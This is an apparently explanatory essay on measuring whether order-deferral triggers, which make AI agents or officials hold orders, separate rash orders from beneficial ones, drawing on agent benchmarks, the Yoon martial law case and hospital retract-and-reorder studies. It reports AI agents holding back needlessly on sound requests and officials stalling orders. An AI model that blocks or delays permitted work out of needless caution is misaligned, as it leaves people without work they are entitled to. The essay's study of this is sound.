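# How to measure whether an order-deferral trigger separates rash orders from beneficial ones

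## What a deferral trigger does and why its errors are hard to count

An order-deferral trigger is a rule that makes an AI system or an official hold an order for a limited time instead of carrying it out at once. An order is an instruction from someone with authority who expects others, human or AI, to carry it out. The issuer is the person or body that gives the order, such as a minister, a company board or the owner of an AI agent (a program that can send emails, move money or change files on someone's behalf). The issuer learns that the order is on hold and can then confirm, change or withdraw it.

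Deferral triggers exist because some orders are rash, meaning that informed reflection at the time would have stopped or changed them, though people dispute what counts as informed reflection. Other orders are beneficial, meaning that they do more good when carried out promptly than when delayed. A useful trigger defers many of the rash orders and few of the beneficial ones. It is hard to tell whether a given trigger does this, mostly because nobody keeps a list of rash orders.

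### What a trigger looks for

Deferral is done openly, unlike stalling, the informal delay that human subordinates have long practised. Government Executive's *Ignoring Trump's Orders, Hoping He'll Forget* (2019) describes US officials stalling in this way by slow-walking presidential orders. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an open pause by an AI agent, which would block the agent's next action without ending the task, name the condition that the action failed to meet, and leave a record that people can audit. The record matters most for measurement, because deferrals can't be counted without a log of what the trigger held and on which ground. The log should leave out accidental delays. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, does not count an agent as abstaining if it fails to carry out a dangerous instruction only because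 something in its environment got in the way. By the same standard, an order that sat for three days because the office was shut does not count as deferred.

Published rules for AI systems suggest three sample criteria: whether anyone can undo the action, how large its effects are, and whether it conflicts with aims the issuer stated earlier.

Irreversibility is the most familiar reason to defer an order. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, asked for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In an example from *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a user tells an agent to clean up the generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail image to the trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, is a reasonable way to comply. Permanently deleting it would be a less reasonable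 response to the same request. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an irreversible step can rule out any later correction, so a pause is most valuable before that step.

Size of effect covers money, reputation, health, legal position and the number of people affected. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want a written policy to define "large" for particular tools or kinds of action, so that the agent does not guess from the wording of the request. A threshold such as "any payment above $50,000" also helps the evaluator, because two people who apply it to the same order will get the same result.

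Detecting that an order conflicts with the issuer's earlier aims requires knowing more about the issuer. In an example from OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, a user has asked the model to keep them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model places the order if the user acknowledges the earlier instruction and overrides it, and otherwise checks first. thezvi would like people to be able to bind themselves more tightly than this. If the same user wants cupcakes for their child's school class, the model should order them without asking, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. A cruder trigger that fired on the word "cake" would hold both orders, including the cupcakes it should let through.

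The criterion for deferring is worth writing down rather than leaving to an agent's judgment. Pochampally gave ten AI models pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in a single feature. Making the action irreversible made the models 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points less likely to proceed, depending on the model, and raising the stakes made them 0 to 65 points less likely. Some of that spread is noise, because 13 of the 24 pairs testing these two features also changed something else. But when three of the models were given an explicit rule, they decided correctly 97.3% to 100% of the time, averaged across the cases where they should act and the cases where they should ask. With a written criterion, most of the remaining errors should therefore come from the criterion itself, and those are the errors worth measuring.

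The trigger will make many errors because none of its three criteria measures rashness. A board may close a factory after a year of study, a decision that is large and irreversible but not rash, while a manager may rashly send a minor instruction in anger. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* comes closer to rashness when it suggests that an AI adviser might ask whether a consequential decision should be made quickly, alone or on current information. Those questions concern how the issuer reached the decision, which an order's text seldom shows.

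### Why selectivity matters

If delay did no harm, the sensible policy would be to defer every order. In *The case for slower foreign policy decisionmaking*, Wittes urged incoming US officials to slow down enough to question their own assumptions, because fast thinking breeds overconfidence and ill-fitting analogies. Wittes also noted the complaint that the previous administration had missed opportunities because of its deliberation. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists as faults both checking in more than necessary on simple tasks and taking actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm merely because someone asked.

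Many evaluations measure only one of these faults. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that researchers have built good tests of how often models refuse safe requests, but that these tests cannot measure how often a model goes ahead when it should have stopped. Evaluating a trigger requires both counts, taken on the same set of orders.

### Four results and the rates built on them

A hypothetical organisation issues 2,000 orders a year, 40 of them rash. Its trigger defers 100 orders, of which 28 are rash. Each order falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is rash and whether the trigger defers it.

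| | Rash | Not rash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 28 (rash orders held) | 72 (needless deferrals) | 100 |
| Not deferred | 12 (misses) | 1,888 (rightly left alone) | 1,900 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

Four rates follow.

- Precision is the share of deferred orders that were rash: 28 of 100, or 28%.
- Recall is the share of rash orders that the trigger deferred: 28 of 40, or 70%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of non-rash orders that the trigger deferred: 72 of 1,960, or about 3.7%.
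- The base rate is the share of all orders that are rash: 40 of 2,000, or 2%.

People often confuse the false alarm rate with the shortfall in precision, though the same 72 orders can look very different under each. An issuer looking at the pauses sees that 72% were needless, which is the shortfall in precision. A head of operations looking at all sound orders sees that the trigger delayed only one in 27, which is the false alarm rate. Both figures are correct. Not all 72 were necessarily beneficial orders harmed by the delay. Some would have done just as well on Thursday as on Tuesday, and counting the others doesn't measure how much they lost.

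Other authors use different names for these errors. Pochampally reports "under-intervention" (acting where most human annotators would not) and "over-intervention" (holding back where most would act). The under-intervention rate is one minus recall, and the over-intervention rate is the false alarm rate, with the annotators' majority judgment used as the ground truth.

Overall accuracy, the share of all orders that the trigger treats correctly, is a poor guide. The example trigger scores 95.8%. A trigger that never deferred anything would catch none of the 40 rash orders but would still score 98%, because 98% of orders are not rash.

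It is better to compare the trigger with random deferral. If the organisation deferred 100 orders picked at random, on average two would be rash, which gives a precision of 2% and a recall of 5%. The trigger's precision and recall are both 14 times higher for the same number of pauses, and that margin is the evidence that its criterion picks out rash orders better than chance. *System Switch* (2026) applies this test in a related setting, where a fast AI model hands its least confident decisions to a slower one that reasons at length. For the fast model whose confidence best separated its right answers from its wrong ones, handing over the least confident decisions raised accuracy by 0.15 more than handing over the same share at random. For two models whose confidence carried little information, it did no better than handing over decisions at random.

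### How the base rate drives precision

Precision depends on how common rash orders are as well as on the trigger. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works through the relation for tools that flag US defendants as likely to commit violence before trial. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false alarm rate. Then:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

In the running example, the numerator is 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014. The denominator adds 0.98 × 0.0367 = 0.036 to that, for a total of 0.050, so the ratio is 28%.

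Now suppose a calmer year in which only 10 of the 2,000 orders are rash. Keep the trigger exactly as good as before, with the same recall and the same false alarm rate. It holds 7 of the 10 rash orders, along with about 73 of the 1,990 others. Precision falls to about 9%, although nothing about the trigger has changed. Where the organisation used to hold three or four orders for each rash one it found, it now holds more than eleven. A precision figure from one year or one department therefore says little about another unless the base rate comes with it. (The calculation also assumes that the rash orders of a calm year are as easy to recognise as those of a bad year, which they may not be.)

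The same relation shows how well a trigger must distinguish rash orders from others. Pollanen's likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false alarm rate, or how many times more likely the tool is to flag a true case than a false one. For half its flags to be right, a trigger needs a ratio of about 32 at a base rate of 3%, and 49 at 2%. The example trigger's ratio is 19, well above the range of roughly 2 to 6 that published evidence gives for existing tools in the field Pollanen studied. If 2% of orders are rash, a trigger in that range would have a precision between 4% and 11%.

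Results from test sets need the same correction. In *DelegationBench*, most annotators wanted the agent to hold back in 80 of the 149 scenarios with a majority label, a base rate of 54%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that agreed with them most, went ahead in 20.2% of those cases and held back needlessly in 29.0% of the rest. Its precision on that mix of cases is about 76%. With the same two error rates in the invented organisation, it would hold about 600 orders a year, of which 32 would be rash, for a precision of about 5%. A precision figure from a balanced test set therefore should not be applied to an office. This is not a criticism of the benchmark, because Pochampally does not claim that the scenarios occur in realistic proportions.

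Low precision also does damage over time. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) lists the harms as wasted money, overloaded staff and alarm fatigue, in which people come to ignore true alarms as well as false ones. After 72 needless pauses, an issuer may well confirm the next rash order without reading the notice.

### Four obstacles to counting

The arithmetic above assumes that every number in the table is known. Of these numbers, a real organisation's log records only the two totals at the right, 100 deferred and 1,900 not deferred.

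The most obvious reason these errors are hard to count is that no record shows which orders were rash. Whether an order was rash depends on what its issuer would have done after informed reflection, which usually never took place. An evaluator can look for outward signs, such as a quick withdrawal, or ask people to judge, but people disagree. Pochampally's three annotators were unanimous on 79 of 156 scenarios, split two to one on 70 and reached no majority on seven. Their chance-corrected agreement on whether to act or hold back was 0.543, where 1 is perfect, and Pochampally declines to treat their labels as ground truth. When rash orders are rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can badly distort the count. If reviewers wrongly marked 2% of the 1,960 sound orders as rash, they would add 39 false cases to the 40 real ones.

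Even a perfect label would not show what would have happened if a deferred order had gone out immediately. If the issuer withdraws an order on the second day of a pause, nobody learns what it would have led to on the first. Likewise, when one of the 1,900 orders that went straight through turns out badly, nobody learns whether a pause would have led the issuer to reconsider. More withdrawals among deferred orders do not prove that those orders were rash to begin with, because the pause itself can cause withdrawals by giving issuers an opportunity to drop an order that issuers of undeferred orders never had.

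The people who judge whether an order was rash generally know how it turned out. Hindsight bias makes the outcome look more predictable than it was, and outcome bias makes the decision look better or worse depending on the result. A reviewer who knows that a hurried purchase lost money can easily call it rash, but may call an equally hurried purchase bold if it made money.

Finally, grave orders are rare. Forty rash orders a year may be enough for a rough estimate of recall, but perhaps only two of them could have done serious harm, and with two cases recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The organisation most wants to know about those two, but every potential reviewer has heard what happened afterwards, so hindsight is a problem for them too. Misses are also rare among undeferred orders, at 12 in 1,900, or about one in 158.

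These obstacles determine the order of the work. An evaluator has to define rashness before looking at any results, or the definition will shift to match the orders the trigger holds. The evaluator then labels orders using the issuer's own reversals and the judgments of reviewers who don't know the outcome. Those labels make it possible to estimate what deferral changed and how many rash orders the trigger missed, and then to test the trigger on historical and simulated orders that weren't used to design it. The evaluator weighs benefits against harms last, because whether holding 28 rash orders justifies 72 needless pauses depends on how much harm each pause did and what each rash order would have done.

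## Deciding what counts as a rash order

Before counting the orders that informed reflection would have stopped or changed, an evaluator needs a test that two people could apply to the same order and usually get the same answer. Criminal courts also have to define rashness. A Delhi High Court judgment describes a rash act as primarily an overhasty one, as opposed to a deliberate one, but accepts that a deliberate act can be rash if the person did not take due care. Haste is therefore good evidence of rashness, but the two are not the same. Casemine's *A Juridical Exposition of Rash and Negligent Driving in India* traces the judgment's description to a Supreme Court ruling of 2000.

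### Four tests

The reversal test counts an order as rash if its issuer later withdraws or regrets it. The test is easy to run because a log records each withdrawal with a time and a name, and no outsider has to overrule the issuer. But it favors stubborn issuers, because it counts none of the orders from someone who never backs down as rash.

An order can also be withdrawn even though the person who gave it doesn't regret it. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on late-night television, and it lasted only hours. The Cabinet lifted it because lawmakers had broken through a blockade of soldiers and police and voted to repeal it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). Yoon was still defending the declaration in November 2026, as a warning to the opposition, according to The Korea Times'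 *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). His order would therefore count as a very quick withdrawal but would not appear in a survey of regrets.

People may also regret how an order was carried out while standing by the order itself. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an AI agent for five everyday tasks, including writing and sending an email to a professor. The agent sent the email without showing a preview. The students rated the result 3.7 out of 5 for success, but all 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task. One of them had told the agent to send the email once it was written, and still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. An evaluator who asked these students only "do you regret it?" could easily count an order to send a good email as rash.

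Wording the regret criterion more tightly helps. The labelling rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, count a user's regret only if the user connects it to the AI's influence and to something that actually happened, so plans and general self-reproach don't qualify. An evaluator of orders could likewise ask issuers whether they regret the decision, the way staff carried it out, or only the result.

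The panel test counts an order as rash if informed reviewers, given only what the issuer could have known then, would have stopped or changed it. This test comes closest to the definition of a rash order. It produces votes, reasons and a measure of how far reviewers agree, but it misses whatever the issuer knew and never wrote down. Reviewers may therefore mistake a sound order with a thin file for a rash one, or pass a rash order because it came with a polished memo. The test is also slow. At 20 minutes an order, three reviewers would need a combined 2,000 hours to read a year's orders in the invented organisation. Whoever picks the reviewers gains influence over the results, since a panel of lawyers will probably stop orders that sales managers would let through.

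The outcome test counts an order as rash if its result was worse than the result of not acting. Most people care most about results, and some are easy to see, but an evaluator can only estimate the result of not acting. The test also misses reckless orders that turned out well and labels careful ones rash if they failed through bad luck, which builds outcome bias into the label. This favors lucky issuers, as well as critics who can choose when to measure, since a factory closure may look wise after one year and foolish after five.

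Under the procedure test, an order is rash if the issuer skipped steps that the organisation's own rules require. An evaluator can often check this within a day from minutes, signatures and time stamps. For example, South Korean law required a Cabinet meeting before a declaration of martial law. According to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*, Yoon told six ministers of the plan, summoned six more to make up a quorum, began the meeting once four of those six had arrived, and never notified the other seven ministers. The Supreme Court has since upheld his seven-year sentence for infringing ministers' right to deliberate, among other offences.

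However, a meeting can take place without any deliberation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* reports that the Supreme Court, in a related case against the former prime minister, found that the Cabinet meeting had been little more than a formality. If Yoon had invited all 19 ministers in good time and then ignored them, his order would have passed the procedure test. An evaluator also can't always trust the paperwork, since Yoon's conviction also covers falsifying the proclamation to hide the lapse. The test favors the people who write the rules and issuers who are good at collecting signatures.

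According to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, the court considered separately whether a national emergency existed and whether Yoon had followed the required steps, and answered no to both. An evaluator should also judge substance and procedure separately, because an order can fail on either ground alone.

### Rash and harmful orders

Orders differ in how the issuer reached them and in what they do, and a deferral trigger is meant to deal with the former.

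| | Harmful | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty | A manager, stung by a complaint, closes a customer's account within the minute | A supervisor smells gas and orders everyone out of the building |
| Considered | A board spends a year planning to dump waste in a river | A hospital, after months of testing, orders a switch to a safer drug |

A trigger should hold orders like the manager's. The supervisor's order is just as hasty, but reflection would have supported it, and delaying it could kill people. Even if the smell turns out to come from a drain and everyone loses an afternoon's work, the evacuation wasn't rash, because it was the right order on the evidence available at the time.

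The board's plan is worse than the manager's outburst, and yet it is not a miss for a rashness trigger. A three-day pause gives the board three more days to approve of its own plan. Stopping it is a job for courts, regulators or staff who refuse to take part. (If the board never bothered to find out what was in the waste, its plan may be rash after all, in the Delhi court's sense of a deliberate act done without due care.)

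Mixing the two categories distorts the figures in both directions. Suppose that 20 of the invented organisation's 2,000 orders were carefully considered but harmful, and that the trigger deferred five of them by accident. If the evaluator counted all 20 as rash, those five would raise precision from 28% to 33%, and the other 15, which the trigger was never designed to catch, would lower recall from 70% to 55%. It is better to keep a separate tally of harmful orders, which the organisation will want anyway.

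Real orders don't always fit into one row, because an issuer can think for months about a goal but hardly at all about how to pursue it. The district court that sentenced Yoon to life in prison, a sentence now under appeal, found that he had meant to establish unchecked power for a "considerable" time, which suggests a settled aim. But AP's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) calls the attempt poorly planned.

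### One order under all four tests

At 5:40 on a Friday afternoon, the invented organisation's head of procurement reads an anonymous email accusing a supplier of overbilling. She orders her staff to end the supplier's $180,000 contract at once and cancel a $60,000 advance payment due on Monday. She doesn't get the second signature that the organisation's rules require for ending a contract worth more than $50,000.

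The accusation turns out to be false. Ten days later, though, the supplier goes bankrupt for unrelated reasons, and the organisation would have lost the advance. Finding a replacement costs $15,000, so the organisation is $45,000 better off.

The order was not rash under the reversal test, because she never withdrew it and said at the end of the year that she would do the same again. It was rash by the panel's judgment, because four of the five members who read Friday's file would have held the order until someone compared the invoices with the delivery records, which takes half a day. It was not rash under the outcome test, since not acting would have cost more, but it was rash under the procedure test because the signature was missing.

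Small changes to the story would alter some of these verdicts. If her deputy had signed the form without reading it, the order would pass the procedure test. If the supplier had survived and sued, the order would probably fail the outcome test. In each version she makes the same decision on the same evidence, which is the main argument for using the panel test as the standard and treating the others as easier but rougher measures of rashness.

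### Whose reflection counts

A panel still needs to know whose standard to apply. An issuer will want to know whether the order served their own aims, and an institution will want to know whether it met legal and professional standards, but the people affected by the order may not care about either.

Americans have long argued over a version of this question, namely whether civil servants who obstruct a president's orders are a benign constraint or are usurping power that voters gave to someone else. OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), a rule from the US government's personnel office, holds that a president must be able to carry out an agenda the public endorsed, free from "antidemocratic, unaccountable bureaucratic resistance". The rule makes it easier to dismiss staff in policy-influencing jobs, including those who intentionally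 subvert presidential directives. White (2018), in *Serving Two (or More) Masters*, adds that staff can come to see themselves as keepers of an agency's mission, which they define more broadly than any statute does, and treat elected leaders who disagree as a threat to it. If that is right, when a panel of career officials labels a president's orders rash, the labels may reflect little more than the officials' own politics.

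The opposing case is that a president can abuse power or simply be wrong, and that officials inside the government may be the only people able to object when Congress and the courts do not. Partnership for Public Service's *What Schedule Policy/Career means for the federal workforce* argues that the administration has misdiagnosed the problem, and defends independent oversight and merit-based protections for staff. About 94% of the 40,500 public comments on the proposed rule opposed it, by OPM's own count. But people choose whether to comment, so the figure reflects how strongly opponents felt more than who was right.

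Ingber (2018), in *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State*, leans towards the constraint side but criticises both. Ingber argues that critics overlook how much of officials' authority to object comes from Congress, the courts or the president's own delegation. Ingber also argues that both sides overestimate what officials can do in practice, and that people who rely on officials as a last defence may let Congress and the courts neglect their own duties. White, on the other side, concedes that presidents may be mistaking ordinary inertia for resistance.

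Ingber also observes that what counts as benevolent depends on one's view of the policy. Internal constraints hindered President Obama's attempt to close the detention facilities at Guantánamo Bay, and whether people think that was good or bad depends on whether they supported closing them. The same will happen on a panel if its members can judge an order by whether they would have given it.

A better instruction tells reviewers to accept the issuer's lawful aims and decide whether this issuer, with proper information and time to think, would have stopped or changed the order. Issuers do sometimes change course in this way. Ingber cites President Trump's acknowledged change of mind on Afghanistan in 2017, after meetings with the cabinet and military leaders. The instruction answers the usurpation camp's main complaint, because reviewers may not substitute their own policy. It also keeps much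 of what the other camp values, because proper information includes what the lawyers and experts would have said. It does least for the people affected by the order, because an issuer who cares nothing for them can harm them after full reflection without being rash. Their losses will then appear only in the separate tally of harm.

### Circular labels

An evaluator can also mislabel orders by applying the trigger's own criterion. Suppose the invented organisation's trigger defers large, irreversible orders, and the evaluator labels exactly those orders rash. Precision and recall both become 100%, and the table no longer shows the 72 needless deferrals or the 12 misses, even though the orders themselves haven't changed.

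Published tests come close to this circularity. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian wrote 120 hazardous scenarios for AI agents, each with missing information, an unconfirmed state of affairs or no explicit authorisation. Their guard software checks for the same three gaps. With it in place, agents stopped in 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous scenarios, depending on the model. The 24 safe scenarios don't remove the circularity, because each is a hazardous one with the missing item filled in. The results show how well the software enforces its definition, but they can't show that the definition picks out the right cases. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian acknowledge that it favours explicit, documented authorisation over informal approval. In an office where informal spoken approval is valid, the guard could stop an order that everyone regarded as authorised, and this would be counted as a success.

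*AgentAbstain* includes irreversible actions with substantial consequences as a category of instructions that an agent should not simply carry out. A trigger based on irreversibility and the size of the consequences would score well on this category almost by construction. The category is suitable for testing whether agents notice such actions, but a high score would not be evidence that the actions were rash.

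Milder forms of circularity are easier to miss. Reviewers may learn which orders the trigger held, or their guidance may list irreversibility as a sign of rashness. The procedure test also becomes circular if the trigger looks for missing signatures. Evaluators can avoid these problems by basing the label on evidence the trigger doesn't use, such as what the issuer had read, whom the issuer had consulted and how long the decision took. They can then check how reviewers labeled the orders that meet the trigger's criterion. The label adds information if reviewers call some of these orders rash and others sound, but probably doesn't if they call all of them rash.

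### What to fix in writing

The evaluator should record these choices in a dated document before anyone sees the data, because they can change the result substantially. Suppose that, of the 100 deferred orders, issuers later withdrew 18, a panel would have stopped or changed 28, 22 had worse results than inaction and 41 skipped a required step. Precision then ranges from 18% to 41%, depending on the test. The trigger's designer would be tempted to choose the procedure test, which gives the highest precision, while an issuer tired of interruptions would be tempted by the reversal test, which gives the lowest. The evaluator should name one main test in the document and list the others to be reported beside it.

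The definition should also limit how soon a withdrawal must happen to count. A two-day window misses orders that issuers are slow to regret, while a six-month window includes orders they withdrew because circumstances had changed. Researchers who count retracted medical orders also have to choose a window. The window for withdrawals should start when the issuer gives the order, whether or not the trigger defers it, because starting at execution would give issuers of deferred orders extra days to change their minds. A panel judging whether an order was rash should consider only evidence available when the issuer gave it.

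Evaluators need a rule for what counts as one order, because one decision can look like many. In Yoon's case, the lower court found that he had violated the rights of the seven ministers he never notified, and the appeals court added two whom he had called too late to attend. An evaluator who counted violations would record seven or nine rash orders for one night's decision. A workable rule is to count one decision by one issuer as one order, including every message that repeats it. Under this rule, a memo with four separable instructions contains four orders.

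Some cases will stay uncertain, and the worst option is to drop them without saying so. If reviewers can't decide on 1% of the 1,900 undeferred orders, those 19 orders outnumber the 12 known misses. Counting all 19 as sound leaves recall at 70%, while counting them all as rash cuts it to 47%. The document should require the evaluator to report both figures and should state in advance how many votes make an order rash.

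Finally, many issuers will change an order instead of withdrawing it. The definition counts such an order as rash only if the change is material. Suppose reviewers would have stopped 17 of the 28 rash orders that the trigger held and changed the other 11. Precision is 28% with the changed orders and 17% without them. The evaluator can define a material change as one that alters who receives something, what they receive or when they receive it, or that changes the amount by more than a stated threshold. Correcting a misspelt name is then not material unless the misspelling would have sent the money to someone else.

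## Using the issuer's own reversals as evidence

The reversal test takes the least effort of the four to run, and hospitals have done the most to check its reliability. Their computers record who placed or cancelled each order for drugs, scans or laboratory tests, and when. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) used such records to find orders that clinicians had placed for the wrong patient. Researchers have since extended the method to other errors and interviewed hundreds of clinicians to check it.

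### Retract-and-reorder

The method, called retract-and-reorder, rests on an assumption about behaviour. If a clinician cancels an order within minutes and promptly enters a nearly identical one, the first was probably a mistake, and the element that changed shows what kind. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, describe the steps:

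1. A clinician places an order, cancels it within 30 minutes and enters a replacement within another 10, changing one element such as the dose.
2. A program searches the order log every half hour and flags each such sequence, leaving out batch orders and orders that a computer generated.
3. A researcher phones the clinician within six hours and asks open questions about what happened and why.
4. Two clinicians separately read the answers and classify the event as an error of the expected type or a false positive. A third settles disagreements, and doubtful cases count as false positives.

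The precision of the proxy label is the share of investigated quick reversals that reviewers confirm as real errors. It does not measure how often a trigger's deferrals are right.

In 2018 clinicians at one large New York health system placed 21.4 million orders and retracted 1.8% of them within 30 minutes, more than 1,000 a day. In a preliminary check by Spector and colleagues, reviewers looked at retractions in which the clinician changed only how often a patient should get a drug, and confirmed 130 of 151 as errors (86%, with an exact binomial 95% interval of 80% to 91%). *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) gives a figure of 76.2% for wrong-patient orders. A quick cancellation is a fairly good sign of error even when no replacement follows. In *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations* (Adelman,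 2022), reviewers confirmed 260 of 344 retractions of any kind as errors (75.6%).

The phone calls take the most work, but they have corrected some wrong beliefs. Focus groups and surveys had led researchers to think that clinicians put orders on the wrong patient mainly by clicking a neighbouring name in a list. When researchers asked clinicians soon after the event, misclicks of this kind explained only 10.6% of the errors, while interruptions explained 80.6%. Some hospital systems instead use a drop-down menu to ask clinicians why they are voiding an order (marking it as entered in error), but this is a poor substitute for a conversation. Across three studies that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, the selected reasons were accurate between 48% and 80% of the time.

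### Choosing the time window

A longer window catches more reversals, but the later ones may be less likely to correct an error. In *Identifying and Quantifying Medication Errors*, a small early study by Koppel, Leonard and colleagues (2008), reviewers judged that two-thirds of the drug orders doctors stopped within 45 minutes were inappropriate, compared with 55% of those stopped within two hours.

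A longer window's overall precision can differ from the precision of the events that the extra minutes add. Subtracting the short window's counts from the long window's gives the precision of those added events, shown here using figures from Spector and colleagues (wrong frequency) and Adelman (wrong patient).

| Error type | Short window | 30-minute window | Added events only |
|---|---|---|---|
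| Wrong frequency | 78 of 89 (88%), 5 minutes | 130 of 151 (86%) | 52 of 62 (84%) |
| Wrong patient | 188 of 245 (77%), 10 minutes | 212 of 329 (64%) | 24 of 84 (29%) |

For wrong-frequency orders, the longer window has almost no drawback. It more than doubles the number of events in the full data, from 6,184 to 13,186, and halves the sample a trial would need, from about 126,000 to 61,000. For wrong-patient orders, it mostly adds noise, probably because a doctor who has opened the wrong record notices almost at once, so someone who cancels 20 minutes later usually has another reason.

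The invented organisation will need a window of days, because boards and managers reconsider more slowly than doctors correct a dose. It could pilot the interviews on withdrawals made up to a month after each order, calculate the precision for each added week, and end the window when most of a week's withdrawals no longer reflect second thoughts. It should then record that window in the dated document before the main count begins.

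### What near misses can support

Most of the hospital events are near misses, errors that someone caught before they reached a patient. Their advantage is that there are many of them. Adelman cites a mean of nine wrong-patient orders per hospital per year in a database of reported errors, whereas studies using the automated measure have found thousands a year.

Numbers on that scale let researchers test advice that had rested on expert opinion. A US government guide recommended that hospitals let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019) randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to a limit of one or four open records and tracked 12.1 million orders. Wrong-patient errors occurred at a rate of 90.7 per 100,000 ordering sessions under the one-record limit and 88.0 under the four-record limit, a difference that chance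 could easily explain. The result did not support the guide, but it did not refute it either, because clinicians who could open four records still completed 66% of their sessions with only one open.

Imperfect labels were good enough for this purpose because the trial compared two groups. Neither setting delayed orders, so clinicians in both groups had about the same chance to retract a mistake.

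The case for studying near misses also assumes that they have the same causes as harmful errors. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, rely on this assumption when they treat fewer retractions as a sign of fewer wrong-patient orders. The assumption is more plausible for misclicks than for rash decisions. Whether a doctor notices a misclick may be a matter of luck, but a manager who withdraws an angry order within hours may reason quite differently from one who defends it for a year.

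### A procedure for deferred orders

The log should show whether the issuer withdrew each deferred order, changed it, reaffirmed it or let it lapse, and when. It should also give the issuer's reason in their own words and name anyone who prompted the decision. Without the reaffirmations, nobody can work out what share of issuers changed their minds. The log should also record whether any part of the order had already taken effect, because a cancellation can come too late, as sometimes happens in hospitals. King, Abraham and colleagues (2021) note in *Predicting self-intercepted medication ordering errors using machine learning* that about 22% of voided drug orders had reached the patient.

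Someone outside the issuer's chain of command should then interview the issuer within about six hours of the decision. "What happened after you gave the order?" is a better opening than "Was it a mistake?", which invites a denial. Adelman warns that some clinicians may have been reluctant to admit an error, even with careful wording.

Two of the hospital researchers' practices would not transfer well. They interviewed only during business hours on weekdays, so they could not have asked about the head of procurement's order at 5:40 on a Friday afternoon until Monday. They also waited three months after each interview or refusal before approaching the same clinician again. If ten people give most of an organisation's deferred orders, that rule allows about 40 interviews a year for 100 deferrals. A two-minute call after every decision would be better.

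The interviewer's main job is to find out why the issuer changed course, since only some reasons suggest that the order was rash.

*Second thoughts* count as evidence. These are reversals in which the issuer looked again at what was known, or knowable, when they gave the order and came to a different view. A colleague may have prompted them to reconsider. According to *Identifying drug orders stopped within 45 minutes of prescribing*, a US government summary of the study by Koppel and colleagues, nurses, pharmacists or other doctors often prompted the decision to stop an order.

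A reversal prompted by *new information*, meaning information that arose after the order, does not count as evidence that the order was rash. Hospital reviewers likewise classify a change as a false positive when it follows a fresh laboratory result. But issuers may call information new when they just hadn't looked for it before. Suppose the head of procurement withdrew her Friday order on Monday because the delivery records matched the invoices. Those records already existed on Friday, so her withdrawal would be a second thought. If the supplier had offered a refund over the weekend, that would be new information. The interviewer should therefore ask when the information became available, as well as when the issuer learned of it.

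Many orders lapse because the issuer forgets them. *Abandoned Inpatient Orders* (2026) covers 6.8 million drug orders at two health systems. Clinicians left 11.2% of the orders they started at one system, and 25.0% at the other, unsigned after a day. They re-entered more than half of these within 24 hours, which suggests that interruptions caused many of the lapses. Officials who stall in the hope that a leader will forget an order are relying on the same weakness. An evaluator should therefore ask the issuer of each lapsed order whether they still want it.

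*Pressure* means the issuer still wanted the order but gave way, as Yoon did when lawmakers voted down martial law. It differs from advice, which changes the issuer's own view. A private interview is more likely to reveal whether that view changed than a form the issuer's boss can read.

*Fatigue* may lead an issuer to drop a sound order rather than keep explaining it, or to confirm a rash one without reading the notice. The log can help identify these unread confirmations, since one that arrives four seconds after a two-page notice probably involved no reflection.

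Suppose the invented organisation interviews everyone whose order the trigger deferred, with these results:

| Issuer's action | Second thoughts | New information | Pressure | Forgetting or fatigue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrew | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Changed materially | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Let lapse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Reaffirmed | | | | | 62 |

The trigger's true precision in the example is 28%. Counting every order that didn't go ahead as given would put it at 38%, while counting only second thoughts puts it at 21%. The lower figure misses seven rash orders that issuers reaffirmed. The interviews make it possible to exclude orders that changed for reasons other than second thoughts, but they can't correct for rash orders that were never reversed.

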